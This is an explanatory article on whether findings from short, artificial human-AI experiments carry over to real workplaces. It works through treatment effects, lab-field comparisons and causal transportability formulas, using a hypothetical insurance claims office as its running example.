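# Can Results from Toy Human-AI Experiments Transfer to Real Workplaces?

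## What toy human-AI experiments are and what they are asked to predict

A toy human-AI experiment is a study in which people do a short, simplified or invented task with an AI system, outside their normal job. Psychologists, computer scientists and economists run these experiments to measure how AI help changes what people do, for instance whether they decide more accurately or follow wrong advice. When a study finds that AI help raised performance, an organisation such as an insurer may want to predict what would happen if it gave its own staff a similar system. The insurer's office is then the target setting, the workplace the prediction is about. The experimenters have usually never observed the people or the work there.

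A study can answer a different question from the one a decision-maker has without anyone noticing. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run trials of how access to a language model changes human performance. Companies and governments use such trials when deciding whether to deploy a model and how to govern it. One interviewee described a frequent confusion between how well people do a task with AI now and how well they would do it a few years after a launch, once they had become much better at using AI. A trial measures current performance, but whoever decides about the launch often needs to know about later performance.

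### Three common designs

In a judgement task with AI advice, participants work through a series of cases or questions, and the researchers show some of them an AI system's output. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments of this kind with 3,132 people. Participants from Prolific, a website for paid online tasks, answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers randomly chose who could also consult a language model, and they picked details that the model got wrong almost every time. In the first experiment, participants declined 36% of the questions without the model and 6% with it. In a replication, they declined 44% without it and 3% with it. In a later experiment, with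 no money at stake, access to the model reduced correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9.

These figures measure reliance, or how far people follow an AI system's output, whether it is right or wrong. They don't show how accurate people are with AI help in general, which Marcoccia and colleagues say they did not set out to measure. In judgement experiments where the AI is mostly correct, its advice tends to improve accuracy. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten data sets with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, on subjects ranging from skin cancer to the sentiment of beer reviews. The AI was right in 77% of cases. In the five data sets that allowed a comparison by skill, the low, middling and high-performing groups all did better with AI advice than without it.

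Another large group of toy experiments uses games with an AI partner. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, count over 700 papers that use one game, Overcooked, to study coordination with unfamiliar partners. In the game, two cooks share a kitchen and score by delivering dishes. In their own experiment, 73 people from Prolific played a short round with each of six AI partners, in random order, and then rated them. The partner that the researchers had trained on many kitchens and many simulated teammates earned the highest joint score. No participant played without an AI partner, so the scores compare the six partners but do not measure what AI help adds, which is the first thing an employer would ask about.

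The third design is the timed professional exercise. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) used a real test that an organisation had given to applicants for a data-scientist job. The applicants had several days and no AI. Study participants had AI help but only 30 minutes, too little for a person or a model alone to do the task adequately, and the median participant completed half of it. Participants then did two related subtasks without AI. The time limit imitates the time pressure of real work, as intended, but it also removes the chance to review the work and rethink it overnight. Other exercises focus on comparing AI-assisted work with unaided work. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment on whether designers and non-designers finish common design jobs sooner with AI tools.

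### From crowd platforms to workplace records

The film quiz and the cooking game are among the experiments least like ordinary work. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) describes an experiment that is a little closer. It hired 450 freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace for contract work, to categorise images for 30 minutes with AI recommendations. The workers knew that 30% of them would receive a second job offer, with guidance from a personnel specialist who reviewed their profiles. What the specialist could see was randomised. In one group, the specialist saw only the worker's accuracy, not how often the worker had switched to the AI's answer. The job was small, but the workers had a reason to care how they looked to an employer, which few crowd studies offer. A timed exercise with professionals uses material closer to real work, but its circumstances are less realistic because no client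 is waiting for the result.

In a field experiment, researchers randomise access to an AI system while people do their real work. Researchers can also study workplace records, such as a firm's logs from before and after it introduced an AI system. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites both kinds of work. Three of the studies were field experiments, in which developers at big companies finished more tasks when they had an AI tool to help them write code. In a call-centre study based on records, an AI assistant helped novice and lower-skilled agents most. Records can cover months of real work, but managers or workers may have decided who got the AI first, and those people may already have differed from the rest.

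*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations by who takes part and what they do. The paper is about interpretability, the property of an AI system that lets people understand its outputs, but its categories are useful for any study of people working with AI. Application-grounded evaluation puts real people on real tasks, such as doctors making diagnoses. Human-grounded evaluation puts real people, who can be laypeople, on simplified tasks that keep "the essence of the target application". Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people. Studies in which experts do a shortened or partial version of their own task still count as application-grounded, and the taxonomy does not account for how long participants work or for whom, so a half-hour exercise with professionals can fall in the same category as a year-long study in a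 hospital.

Much of the evidence on reliance is human-grounded. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 papers on whether people follow AI advice when they should, and 20 of them used novices. A proxy task is a simpler task meant to keep the essence of the real one. Doshi-Velez and Kim listed which factors matter in designing such tasks as an open problem, and success on a proxy task may not track success on the real task.

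### Treatment effects and validity

A forecast starts from a treatment effect: the difference that giving people the AI system makes to an outcome, compared with not giving it. Write Y(1) for a person's outcome with the system and Y(0) for the same person's outcome without it. Nobody can observe both at once, but random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so the difference between their mean outcomes estimates

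E[Y(1) − Y(0) | S = 1],

where S = 1 marks people who are in the study. The organisation wants the same average over its own staff. Degtiar and Rose (2021), in *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability*, call the first quantity the sample average treatment effect and the second the population average treatment effect. The two come apart when an effect modifier, a characteristic such as experience that changes the size or sign of the effect, is more common in one group than in the other. If the AI helped everybody equally, the make-up of the sample would not matter.

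Many AI researchers say "uplift" instead of "treatment effect." *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns against treating the terms as equivalent, because "uplift" implies an improvement and a treatment effect can be negative, as it was for accuracy in the film quiz.

Three kinds of validity affect whether an estimate deserves any weight in a forecast. Internal validity means the estimate is unbiased for the people the sample represents. Secret chatbot use in the control group weakens it. Construct validity is how well what the researchers measured or manipulated matches the concept they had in mind. For example, if an essay score rises because AI text is long and fluent, the increase is poor evidence that anyone's reasoning improved. External validity is the extent to which an effect holds for other people, tools, outcomes and settings.

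A study can be flawless on the first two counts and still mislead an employer. Degtiar and Rose point out that the error from an unrepresentative randomised trial can exceed the error from confounding in an observational study, where treatment isn't randomly assigned. A randomised crowd experiment is therefore not automatically better evidence than a firm's own records. Which is better depends on how much the crowd differs from the firm's workers and how much the AI's apparent effect in the records reflects who received it.

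The term for extending a result depends on where the participants came from. Generalising means extending it to a target population that includes the study's population, as when an insurer randomises 200 of its 2,000 claims handlers and forecasts for all 2,000. Transporting means extending it to a population that lies at least partly outside the study's, as when a result from Prolific participants is used to make a prediction about an insurance office. *Bayesian Propensity Score Predictive Inference for Extending Trial Findings to Target Populations* (2026) makes the same distinction for medical trials, according to whether the trial is embedded in the target population or separate from it. An effect is transportable when researchers can compute it for the new setting from the experiment plus non-experimental data from that setting. They can examine whether this is possible with selection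 diagrams, which are causal graphs that mark each mechanism that may differ between the settings. A further condition is overlap, which means that every kind of person or case in the target setting must also have appeared in the study.

Most statistical methods for either job account only for differences in people's characteristics. According to Degtiar and Rose, they assume that the setting, the treatment and the way outcomes are measured stay the same. That may be roughly true for a drug given in two hospitals, but all three often differ between a half-hour web task and a salaried job.

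### The claims office and the four dimensions

Suppose an online experiment finds that AI advice raises the share of correct decisions by 8 percentage points. Of the participants, 80% were novices, who gained 10 points, and 20% were experienced, who gained nothing:

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

An insurance claims office wants to use the result to forecast the effect on its own handlers. The average effect of 8 describes neither group of participants, and it would change with the mix of the two groups even if the office matched the experiment in every other way. Reweighting the two group effects can correct for a different mix, but not for differences in the software or the job.

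*A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity* (Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong, 2026) builds on a taxonomy by Egami and Hartman that splits external validity into four dimensions: people, treatment, outcomes and context. The office has to write a sentence about itself for each dimension before anyone calculates anything.

| Dimension | What the headline result leaves open | Sentence the office has to write |
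|---|---|---|
| People | Whether the office has the same mix of novices and experienced staff | "The forecast is for all handlers employed next spring, of whom … % are novices." |
| Treatment | Which AI gave the advice, how often it was right, and what the comparison group used | "Handlers will see system … before they decide, and the comparison is with the software they use today." |
| Outcomes | Who judged a decision correct, and how soon | "A decision is correct if an audit after … months upholds it." |
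| Context | Deadlines, supervision and consequences | "Handlers decide … claims a day, and a supervisor checks … % of them." |

The first sentence is harder than it looks. In a judgement task the unit of analysis is a decision, one person facing one case, so the sentence should describe the mix of cases as well as the mix of people. This includes the base rate, which is the share of cases where the thing looked for, such as fraud, is present.

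Small changes in the treatment can matter a good deal. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues in which 206 law students worked with legal complaints. AI highlighting cut the time they needed by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality, though both could be described as "AI help with documents". The AI's accuracy also matters. Estimates from Berger and colleagues imply that advice raised human accuracy by about 5.5 points on cases where the AI was right and lowered it by about 5.3 points where it was wrong. With an AI that is right 77% of the time, the net gain is roughly 0.77 × 5.5 − 0.23 × 5.3, or about 3 points. If people relied in the same way on an AI that was right 40% of the time, they would lose about 1 point. In practice, they might notice the poorer advice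 and rely on it less.

Outcomes in experiments and workplaces usually differ in how soon they are known and who judges them. An experimenter with an answer key can mark a decision within seconds, but a claims office may not learn of a wrong payment for months, if ever. Its managers may also care more about the cost of errors than their number.

A characteristic that could describe either the participants or the context counts as context if it did not vary within the experiment. Both novices and experienced people took part, so the effect can be estimated for each group. But if no participant had a supervisor, the data can't show how supervision changes the effect, and recruiting ten thousand more unsupervised participants wouldn't help. The same problem can arise even with several experiments. Boyarsky and colleagues used trials of small loans in six countries to predict the effect in a seventh,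 Bosnia and Herzegovina. Six countries give at most five independent comparisons, but the analysis had nine terms for how lending environments differ, so at least four combinations of those terms remained undetermined however many households took part. A single online experiment gives no comparisons between contexts.

Without enough comparisons, a forecaster may still be able to give a range. In a small example adapted from the same paper, advice adds 2 points in an experiment with neither deadlines nor supervision, and 14 points in an experiment with both. The claims office has only deadlines. Together the two features add 12 points, but the experiments cannot show how much each contributes. If their contributions simply add up, and neither feature can shift the effect by more than 10 points in either direction, deadlines must add between 2 and 10 points. The effect in the office then lies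 between 4 and 12 points. This range depends on the 10-point cap, which comes from judgement about the work and not from the data.

The range establishes the sign of the effect but leaves its size uncertain by a factor of three. Egami and Hartman treat predicting the sign and predicting the size as separate goals. An office that wants to know whether the software is worth its licence fee needs the size. One that wants to know whether advice would help or harm accuracy may need only the sign, which can be predicted under weaker assumptions. Researchers can vary the participants, the version of the AI, the outcome measure or the context, and check whether the sign stays the same. If it does, the sign carries over to the target setting, provided that the effect there lies within the range of the effects they measured. The claims office has two measured effects, a gain of 10 points for novices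 and zero for experienced participants. If it employs only experienced handlers, these results give it no grounds for predicting a gain.

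## How often laboratory and game results have held in the field

Psychologists and economists have studied many questions both in the laboratory and in the field, and several researchers have counted how often the results agree. The largest counts predate language models and cover topics as varied as leadership and aggression. A forecaster can use these counts as a starting estimate, then revise it for the differences between a particular experiment and a particular office.

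### Paired laboratory and field effects

Mitchell (2012), in *Revisiting Truth or Triviality*, reviewed more than 1,100 papers to find meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many earlier ones) that had averaged laboratory and field results separately. The review found 82 usable meta-analyses, which provided 217 pairs of effects. Most pairs compare the average laboratory and field effects on the same topic, but a few compare less realistic with more realistic conditions, such as imagined and real offences in research on forgiveness.

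Mitchell expressed every effect as a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1 and is zero when two things are unrelated. Effects of up to .20 in either direction count as small, those up to .40 as medium and the rest as large. The figures below leave out one extreme pair, which would lower the overall correlation between laboratory and field effects from .71 to .64.

| Laboratory effects | Correlation with field effects | Share that changed sign in the field |
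|---|---|---|
| All | .71 | 14% |
| Industrial-organisational psychology | .89 | 3% |
| Social psychology | .53 | 26% |
| Small | .47 | 23% |
| Medium | .56 | 6% |
| Large | .83 | 3% |

Industrial-organisational psychology is the study of people at work, including how firms select, train and evaluate them. Most toy AI experiments share its subject matter, so its rate of sign changes between laboratory and field is relevant to them, but that rate depends on who sorted the pairs. Under the subject codes of a psychology database, 2 of 71 workplace effects (3%) changed sign. When Mitchell sorted the pairs independently, 8 of 96 (8%) did, compared with 23% in social psychology. The correlation between laboratory and field results also varied within workplace research, from .97 for organisational behaviour to .74 for personnel evaluation and job performance, which employers usually hope AI will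 improve.

Small effects reverse more often largely because they start close to zero. In Mitchell's data, the gap between a laboratory effect and its field counterpart had a standard deviation of .18. If the gaps follow a bell curve with that spread, centred on zero, a laboratory effect of .10 would shrink by more than .10 in the field, and so change sign, about 29% of the time. An effect of .50 would change sign about 0.3% of the time. Some of these reversals would be noise, since two estimates of a tiny effect can fall on opposite sides of zero by chance.

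Social psychologists had studied mostly small effects, which explains only part of their poorer record. Even among small effects, the correlation was lower in social psychology (.30) than in workplace research (.53).

The claims office can put its own number on this scale. Suppose that the 8-point gain in the online experiment was a rise from 60% to 68% correct, with equal numbers of decisions made with and without advice. For two equal groups,

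r = (p₁ − p₀) / (2√(p̄(1 − p̄))) = 0.08 / (2√(0.64 × 0.36)) ≈ 0.08,

where p₁ and p₀ are the shares correct with and without advice and p̄ is their average. An effect of .08 is small, so a cautious forecaster would start with roughly a 23% chance that the effect has the opposite sign in the field. One who trusts the workplace record would start between 3% and 8%. For the fall in declined questions in the film quiz, from 36% to 6%, the same formula gives .37, near the top of the medium range. These values treat each decision separately. Averaging each person's decisions removes some noise and gives a larger r for the same gain, so the forecaster should check which calculation lies behind a published figure.

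### What a high correlation leaves open

A correlation of .89 measures how closely the pairs of laboratory and field effects lie to a straight line. It doesn't mean that 89% of results hold, or that field effects are 89% as large as laboratory ones. If every field effect were exactly half its laboratory counterpart, the correlation would be 1, but an employer who had planned on the laboratory figure would get half the expected benefit.

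*Reconciling the Two Disciplines of Organisational Science* reports shrinkage of about that size across 203 pairs of effects, all of them about work. The average effect was .25 in the laboratory and .14 in the field. The rank order of the effects matched less well than in Mitchell's workplace pairs, with a correlation of .61. Mitchell found no average shrinkage, with laboratory and field effects both averaging .17. The work-only collection is a sensible default for an insurer because it is the closer match and the more pessimistic of the two. Scaling the 8-point gain by .14/.25 gives about 4.5 points.

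Neither average shows whether an individual finding will hold in the field. Mitchell warns that an organisation deciding whether to introduce a programme needs to know the direction and relative size of its effect, which an overall correlation does not provide. Fradera (2012), in *How do occupational psychology lab experiments hold up in the real world?*, applies the same caution to workplace research despite its good record, and recommends following up laboratory results with studies in real organisations.

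The selection of laboratory-field pairs may also make laboratory results look more transferable than they are. Coppock and Green (2015) reanalysed parallel laboratory and field experiments and found a rank correlation of 0.73 between their results, but cautioned that researchers choose such comparisons ad hoc and report them selectively. These collections include only topics that somebody thought worth studying in both settings, and laboratory findings that looked too artificial may never get a field study.

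### Peer effects and generosity

Research on two narrower questions reached opposite conclusions about whether laboratory results hold in the field. In 2015 the economists Daniel Herbst and Alexandre Mas compared laboratory and field estimates of how much a worker's output changes when a co-worker becomes more productive. They used 11 laboratory experiments and 23 field studies, whose subjects included fruit pickers, supermarket cashiers and physicians. A 1% rise in a co-worker's productivity raised a worker's own by about 0.15% in the laboratory and 0.11% in the field, a difference that chance could easily produce. The gap did not grow when they adjusted for differences in pay schemes and the complexity of the work.

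The laboratory and field averages may differ more than this agreement suggests. Their standard errors, 0.055 and 0.038, imply a 95% interval for the difference of roughly −0.09 to 0.17, so the laboratory effect could still be twice the field effect. The effect also varied widely between studies, with a standard deviation of 0.16 around an overall mean of 0.12. If workplaces follow a bell curve with those values, more than a fifth of them have a negative effect. The laboratory results gave a good picture of both the average and the spread, but that spread would still make a forecast for a single warehouse uncertain.

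Generosity in laboratory games predicted behaviour in the field much less well. *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez, 2015) describes a study of 363 people who came to a London laboratory on three separate days. On the second day, they played seven short games for money. In one, a player decided how to split £10 with an anonymous stranger. In another, a player could send money to a stranger, who received triple the amount and chose how much to return. On the third day, as participants left with their pay in cash, a research assistant asked each of them for a favour or a donation. Of those asked to help carry boxes, 88% did so, while 33% of those asked to give to an environmental charity donated.

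The London participants' decisions in the games predicted almost nothing about how they responded to requests from people waiting outside. Only one of 48 correlations between game decisions and behaviour outside was statistically significant, fewer than the two or three expected by chance. Each request reached only 44 to 73 people, so the study could have missed modest correlations, but it is unlikely to have missed consistently strong ones. Participants were fairly consistent from one game to the next, but that consistency did not extend to their behaviour outside. Correlations between such games and field behaviour are also weak in the wider literature, averaging 0.14 in a 2019 meta-analysis cited in *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* (Wang and Navarro-Martinez, 2023).

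Herbst and Mas compared average effects, estimated on different people in each setting, while Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez checked whether the individuals who gave more in a game also gave more outside it. An average effect can carry over even when the ranking of individuals does not. An employer who wants to know how AI advice affects the typical handler's accuracy needs only the average to carry over. An employer who plans to use a half-hour test to identify the handlers who will follow the AI blindly needs the ranking to carry over, and the results of the generosity games give reason not to assume that it will.

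The peer-effect experiments and the generosity games also differed in how much of the real situation they reproduced. Many of the peer-effect experiments had people do actual tasks beside others, so they included the productive colleague whose effect was being studied. The generosity games deliberately removed context. Wang and Navarro-Martinez restored it step by step in experiments with 440 people, and compared each version of the splitting game with what the same people later gave to a charity collector on a campus square. With the standard game the correlation was 0.21, and replacing the anonymous stranger with a charity didn't improve it. The correlation rose by 0.40 when participants also had to earn the money first, and reached 0.65 when a collector with a bucket asked for the donation face to face. These changes made the game more like the campus collection, but none of them made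 it better at predicting who would follow up an emailed invitation to volunteer.

### Games with AI partners

The same question arises for games that people play with machines. Some are money games like those in London. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus et al., 2021) reports nine experiments with such games, in which people played against either another person or an AI system. Participants expected the AI to be as cooperative as a human, but they cooperated less with it and exploited its cooperation more often. Other games are cooperative video games such as Overcooked, the kitchen game that Zhang and colleagues used. Results from either kind of game depend on features that a workplace may lack.

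Payoffs in the games differ from those at work. The two cooks in Overcooked share a single score, so neither gains by leaving the other to do the work. An employee working with an AI agent may be paid for speed and blamed for mistakes, in which case the best strategy is quite different from maximising a joint score. Exploiting the machine in the money games harms nobody in particular, whereas misusing a scheduling assistant at work usually harms a colleague or a customer. The finding that people exploit machines is therefore most likely to hold in workplaces where staff can't see, or don't care, who is harmed.

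Repeated dealings also change behaviour, even among experienced traders. *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?* (Levitt and List, 2007) describes a study by List of sports-card dealers. In the laboratory, dealers supplied better cards when buyers offered more money, although nothing obliged them to. List then sent buyers to dealers at a card show, without telling the dealers about the study. There, higher offers brought better cards only when the buyer could have the quality verified and might come back. The dealers' apparent fairness depended on reputation or on being watched. A participant in a short round with an unfamiliar AI partner has no future dealings with it to consider, whereas an employee may use the same system every day and adjust to what it has done before.

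People at work also usually know when they are dealing with a machine, but experimenters sometimes hide this from participants. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019) had people play a repeated game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if they cooperate. Software players drew more cooperation than human players did when participants believed the software was human, but this advantage disappeared when participants were told the truth. For a firm whose staff know they are working with software, the results from informed participants are the better basis for a forecast.

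A direct test could follow the London design. Researchers would have employees play the game with several AI partners, let the same employees work with the corresponding systems, and compare the results. If the partner that scored best in the game also helped most at work, the game would be useful for choosing between systems.

### The dispute over artificial experiments

The card dealers belong to a longer argument about what laboratory behaviour reveals. Levitt and List list five influences besides money that can differ between the laboratory and the world: moral considerations, scrutiny by others, the context of the decision, who chooses to take part, and the size of the stakes. They express the idea as

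U(a, v, n, s) = M(a, v, n, s) + W(a, v).

In Levitt and List's model, a person's choice brings a moral payoff and a financial payoff. The stakes affect both, while the strength of social norms and scrutiny affect only the moral payoff. Participants who know that an experimenter is watching should therefore behave better than they would unobserved. In one experiment that Levitt and List cite, 46% of participants gave away at least $3 of $10 under ordinary conditions, and 16% did so when the experimenter could not tell who had given what. Other researchers have since collected data that cast doubt on that difference.

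The worry is weaker for decisions with no moral side, because M then drops out of the model and scrutiny makes no difference. Judging cases with AI advice probably falls in between. A question about the colour of a film costume poses no moral dilemma, but checking an AI's answer takes effort, and a conscientious participant may check more carefully for a researcher than for a manager who never looks.

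Falk and Heckman (2009), in *Lab Experiments Are a Major Source of Knowledge in the Social Sciences*, reject the idea that field evidence is better because it is more realistic. They write an outcome as a function of all its causes,

Y = f(X₁, X₂, …, X_N),

where X₁ might be access to AI advice and the other terms everything else about the people and the setting. Unless the function has a special form, in which X₁ makes its own separate and linear contribution, the effect of changing X₁ depends on the values of the rest. A laboratory fixes one set of values and a card show fixes another. Someone interested in a third setting can't assume that either result applies, and needs a model of how the other causes matter. By this reasoning, a field experiment at a rival insurer is not automatically a better guide to the claims office than a laboratory study. The rival has real claims and real customers,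 but its handlers may have different software, deadlines and experience.

Falk and Heckman add that the laboratory is a good place to test most objections to laboratory experiments. Experimenters can raise the stakes, recruit professionals or vary who is watching, and measure what changes. In one of their examples, workers in a game still worked harder in return for generous wages when the sums were worth three months' income.

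Colin Camerer, another experimental economist, also replied to Levitt and List. He argued that laboratory findings tend to hold up when researchers deliberately match the experiment to the field setting, and that an experiment seeking general principles need not resemble any particular market. Al-Ubaydli and List, in *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics*, answered that strong conclusions would require more field experiments that connect the laboratory to the field. They disagree partly about the burden of proof, since Camerer would presume that a result generalises until somebody shows otherwise, while his critics want evidence first. An insurer about to pay for software has reason to side with the critics, because it bears the cost if the presumption is wrong.

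List has since defended laboratory experiments against readers who took the earlier criticism too far. *Don’t Give Up on Lab Experiments* (List, 2026) argues that laboratory and field experiments estimate different quantities, and that a research programme needs both. In the laboratory, researchers can enforce the conditions for identifying a cause. A field experiment whose subjects don't know about it measures how people respond in an actual market, without the distortions of volunteering and being watched. Treating the two estimates as interchangeable means assuming that the setting makes no difference. This view favours running several kinds of study on the same question, but it is less helpful to an employer who has only one toy experiment and must decide soon.

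Another defence of artificial experiments is that some have purposes other than forecasting. The psychologist Douglas Mook argued in 1983 that many studies test what a theory predicts should happen in the laboratory, or show that something can happen at all, and that such tests may require artificial conditions. Levitt and List accept this for tests of general theories. The film quiz's deliberately unfavourable questions make its error rate useless as a prediction for any office with a better tool, but they suit a test of whether advice stops people from admitting ignorance. Mitchell notes that Mook also thought research findings ultimately matter because they help explain everyday life. The claims office can reasonably conclude from the quiz that its handlers might stop flagging cases they are unsure about. How often they would do so depends on how the office differs from the experiment.

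## Deciding whether an effect can be carried over at all

The track record of laboratory results gives a claims office rough odds that an effect will keep its sign. It can't show which differences between a particular experiment and a particular office matter, or whether the office could correct for them with data it already has. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) sets out a method for answering both questions before anyone looks at the data. Pearl and Bareinboim complain that earlier writers mostly listed threats, the things that might go wrong when a result moves to a new setting, and seldom stated the assumptions under which the move would be sound. Listing threats looks prudent and doesn't commit the writer to an assumption that others could attack.

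### Causal graphs and the do-operator

A causal graph shows each variable as a point, called a node, with arrows from causes to the things they directly affect. For the claims office, let X be whether a handler has AI advice on a claim, Z the handler's experience, and Y whether the decision is correct. Arrows run from X to Y and from Z to Y. If experienced handlers tend not to open the AI tool when they have the choice, another arrow runs from Z to X. A dashed arc joins two variables that share an unmeasured cause. For example, the difficulty of a claim could affect both whether a handler opens the tool and whether the decision is correct.

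Each node has a mechanism, a rule that determines its value from its direct causes and background factors outside the graph. The outcome's rule is y = f(x, z, u), where u covers everything else that affects the decision. The analyst doesn't need to know f, only which variables it may depend on. If no arrow ran from Z to Y, changing only a handler's experience would not change the outcome.

The do-operator distinguishes setting a variable from observing it. P(y | x) is the probability of a correct decision among claims where X happened to equal x. P(y | do(x)) is the probability of a correct decision if somebody set X to x for every claim. The two can differ a lot. If handlers open the tool only for hard claims, they may be right less often on claims with advice than on claims without it, even though the advice helps.

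On the graph, do(x) means deleting every arrow into X, fixing X at x, and leaving all other mechanisms unchanged. A randomised experiment does this in practice, because a coin toss replaces the handler's choice. The treatment effect on the share of correct decisions is P(y | do(1)) − P(y | do(0)).

### Marking where the settings differ

The experiment gives P(y | do(x)), but the quantity needed for the office is P*(y | do(x)), where the asterisk marks the target setting. Pearl and Bareinboim assume that one graph describes both settings. They add selection nodes, labeled S, with arrows to the variables whose mechanisms or background factors are known or suspected to differ between the two. (This S is unrelated to the S = 1 that marks study participants in the formula for the sample average.) The graph with its S nodes is called the selection diagram, and switching the S nodes from one value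 to another represents moving from the study to the office.

The formal definition of transportability uses three inputs: the experimental results, and non-experimental data from both the study population and the target. An effect is transportable if every causal model that fits the diagram and produces these inputs gives the same value for the effect in the target. If two models fit the diagram and produce the same three inputs but different values for the effect, no formula can calculate it from those inputs, and more data of the same kind won't help.

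Pearl and Bareinboim give a condition that an analyst can check by eye. It requires a set of measured variables Z that separates S from the outcome once the treatment is set:

(Y ⊥ S | Z, X) in the graph without the arrows into X.

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and a set that meets the condition is called S-admissible. To check the condition, the analyst traces every path between S and Y, whichever way the arrows point. Holding a variable fixed blocks a path that runs through it, unless two arrowheads on the path meet at that variable. In that case, the path is blocked until the analyst holds fixed the variable or something it affects. For example, suppose hard claims and inexperienced handlers both lead to escalation. Among escalated claims, one from an experienced handler is probably hard, so difficulty and experience become linked even if they are unrelated across all claims.

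With an S-admissible set in hand, two lines of algebra give the general formula:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σz P*(y | do(x), z) P*(z | do(x))

= Σz P(y | do(x), z) P*(z | do(x)).

The first line splits the office's result by level of Z. The second replaces the office's unknown result at each level with the experiment's, which is valid only because Z is S-admissible. The office still has to find P*(z | do(x)) without running the full experiment itself, and the way to do this depends on what Z is.

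### When the staff differ

Suppose S points only at experience. Having AI advice doesn't change how long a handler has already worked, so P*(z | do(x)) is simply the office's staff mix, P*(z):

P*(y | do(x)) = Σz P(y | do(x), z) P*(z).

The office applies the formula once with advice and once without, then subtracts the second result from the first. The experiment found a gain of 10 points for novices and none for experienced participants, with an overall gain of 8 points. If 30% of the office's handlers are novices, its expected gain is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0 = 3 points.

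Frattini, Torkar and colleagues (2026) apply the same reasoning to code review in *Towards Improving the External Validity of Software Engineering Experiments with Transportability Methods*, with generative AI as the treatment and experience as the effect modifier. They simulated 1,000 developers and a trial that recruited about 175 of them, mostly the less experienced, whom AI helped most. The plain difference between the trial's two groups greatly overstated the effect in the population. Two methods that used the population's experience mix came close to the true value, though one was much less stable than the other. The simulation shows that the correction works when the diagram is right, but not whether the diagram is right for any actual team, because the researchers generated the data so that experience was the only effect modifier.

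Some differences need no correction. If office handlers would choose to open the tool more often than participants would, S points at X. The effect still carries over unchanged, because setting X removes every arrow into X.

For other differences between the experiment and the workplace, the correction that seems natural is wrong. In Pearl and Bareinboim's example, language skill is only a proxy for age, and job titles can mislead an office in the same way. Suppose that half the participants are novices who gain 10 points and half are experienced people who gain nothing, for an average of 5, and that all the experienced participants and none of the novices hold senior titles. The office has the same mix of experience, but it promotes people so quickly that 80% of its handlers are "senior". Reweighting by title gives 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2 points. The right answer is still 5, because titles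 don't affect how anyone responds to advice and the mix of experience hasn't changed. Reweighting would be correct if the office had more senior handlers because it employed more experienced people. Records of titles, AI use and outcomes may be consistent with either explanation, so the office needs to know how it assigns titles.

### When staff rely on the AI differently

Reliance lies between having AI advice and getting the decision right. Let Z now be whether a handler adopts the AI's answer on a claim, and let S point at Z because office staff may adopt it more or less readily than crowd workers do. (People's reliance may also change as they get used to a system.) Nobody can adopt advice they don't have, so Z depends on X and the weights must too. Under the right conditions, the office can read them from its own records:

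P*(y | do(x)) = Σz P(y | do(x), z) P*(z | x).

Suppose participants with advice adopted it on half the cases. They were right on 76% of those cases and 60% of the rest, so their overall accuracy was 68%. People without advice were right 60% of the time. If office handlers adopt the advice on only a quarter of claims, their predicted accuracy is 0.25 × 76 + 0.75 × 60 = 64%. The predicted gain is therefore 4 points, compared with 8 in the experiment.

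The formula holds under three conditions. First, S must not also point at the outcome, which means that adopting or rejecting an answer must lead to a correct decision as often in the office as in the study. Second, reliance and the outcome must not share an unmeasured cause. Third, AI access and reliance must not share an unmeasured cause in the office. Otherwise, the handlers who already have the tool will be a poor guide to how everyone would use it. Access and the outcome can share an unmeasured cause, because the experiment randomised access.

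The condition on reliance and the outcome is the one most likely to fail, because experimenters randomise access to advice and leave participants to decide when to follow it. People may follow it mainly on hard cases. Take another experiment with the same headline result, in which half the cases are hard:

| | Correct without advice | Correct with advice | What participants did with the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
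| Hard cases | 50% | 66% | Adopted it |
| Easy cases | 70% | 70% | Decided for themselves |
| All cases | 60% | 68% | Adopted it on half the cases |

Now suppose that office handlers adopt the advice on only half of their hard claims, which is a quarter of all claims. They would get about 50% of the other hard claims right, so their overall accuracy would be 0.25 × 66 + 0.25 × 50 + 0.5 × 70 = 64%, a gain of 4 points. The formula instead gives 0.25 × 66 + 0.75 × 70 = 69%, a gain of 9 points, which wrongly implies that using helpful advice less increases the gain. If both the experimenters and the office had recorded difficulty, the analyst could apply the formula separately to hard and easy claims, provided that some participants had rejected the advice on hard ones.

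The office also needs to know how often its handlers adopt the AI's answer when they have it. Most offices lack this data, and an office that hasn't installed the tool has no records to draw it from. In a footnote, Pearl and Bareinboim mention that a small randomised trial in the target setting could fill the gap by measuring only Z, which here is whether handlers adopt the answer. Such a trial also removes the need to assume that access and reliance have no common cause. Measuring only Z saves a claims office time, because software can log adoption and nobody has to wait for an audit.

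### When the outcome mechanism itself differs

Suppose S points at Y, perhaps because the office judges correctness by audit, whereas the experimenters had an answer key. No variable lies on the arrow from S to Y, so holding variables fixed can't block it, and no S-admissible set exists.

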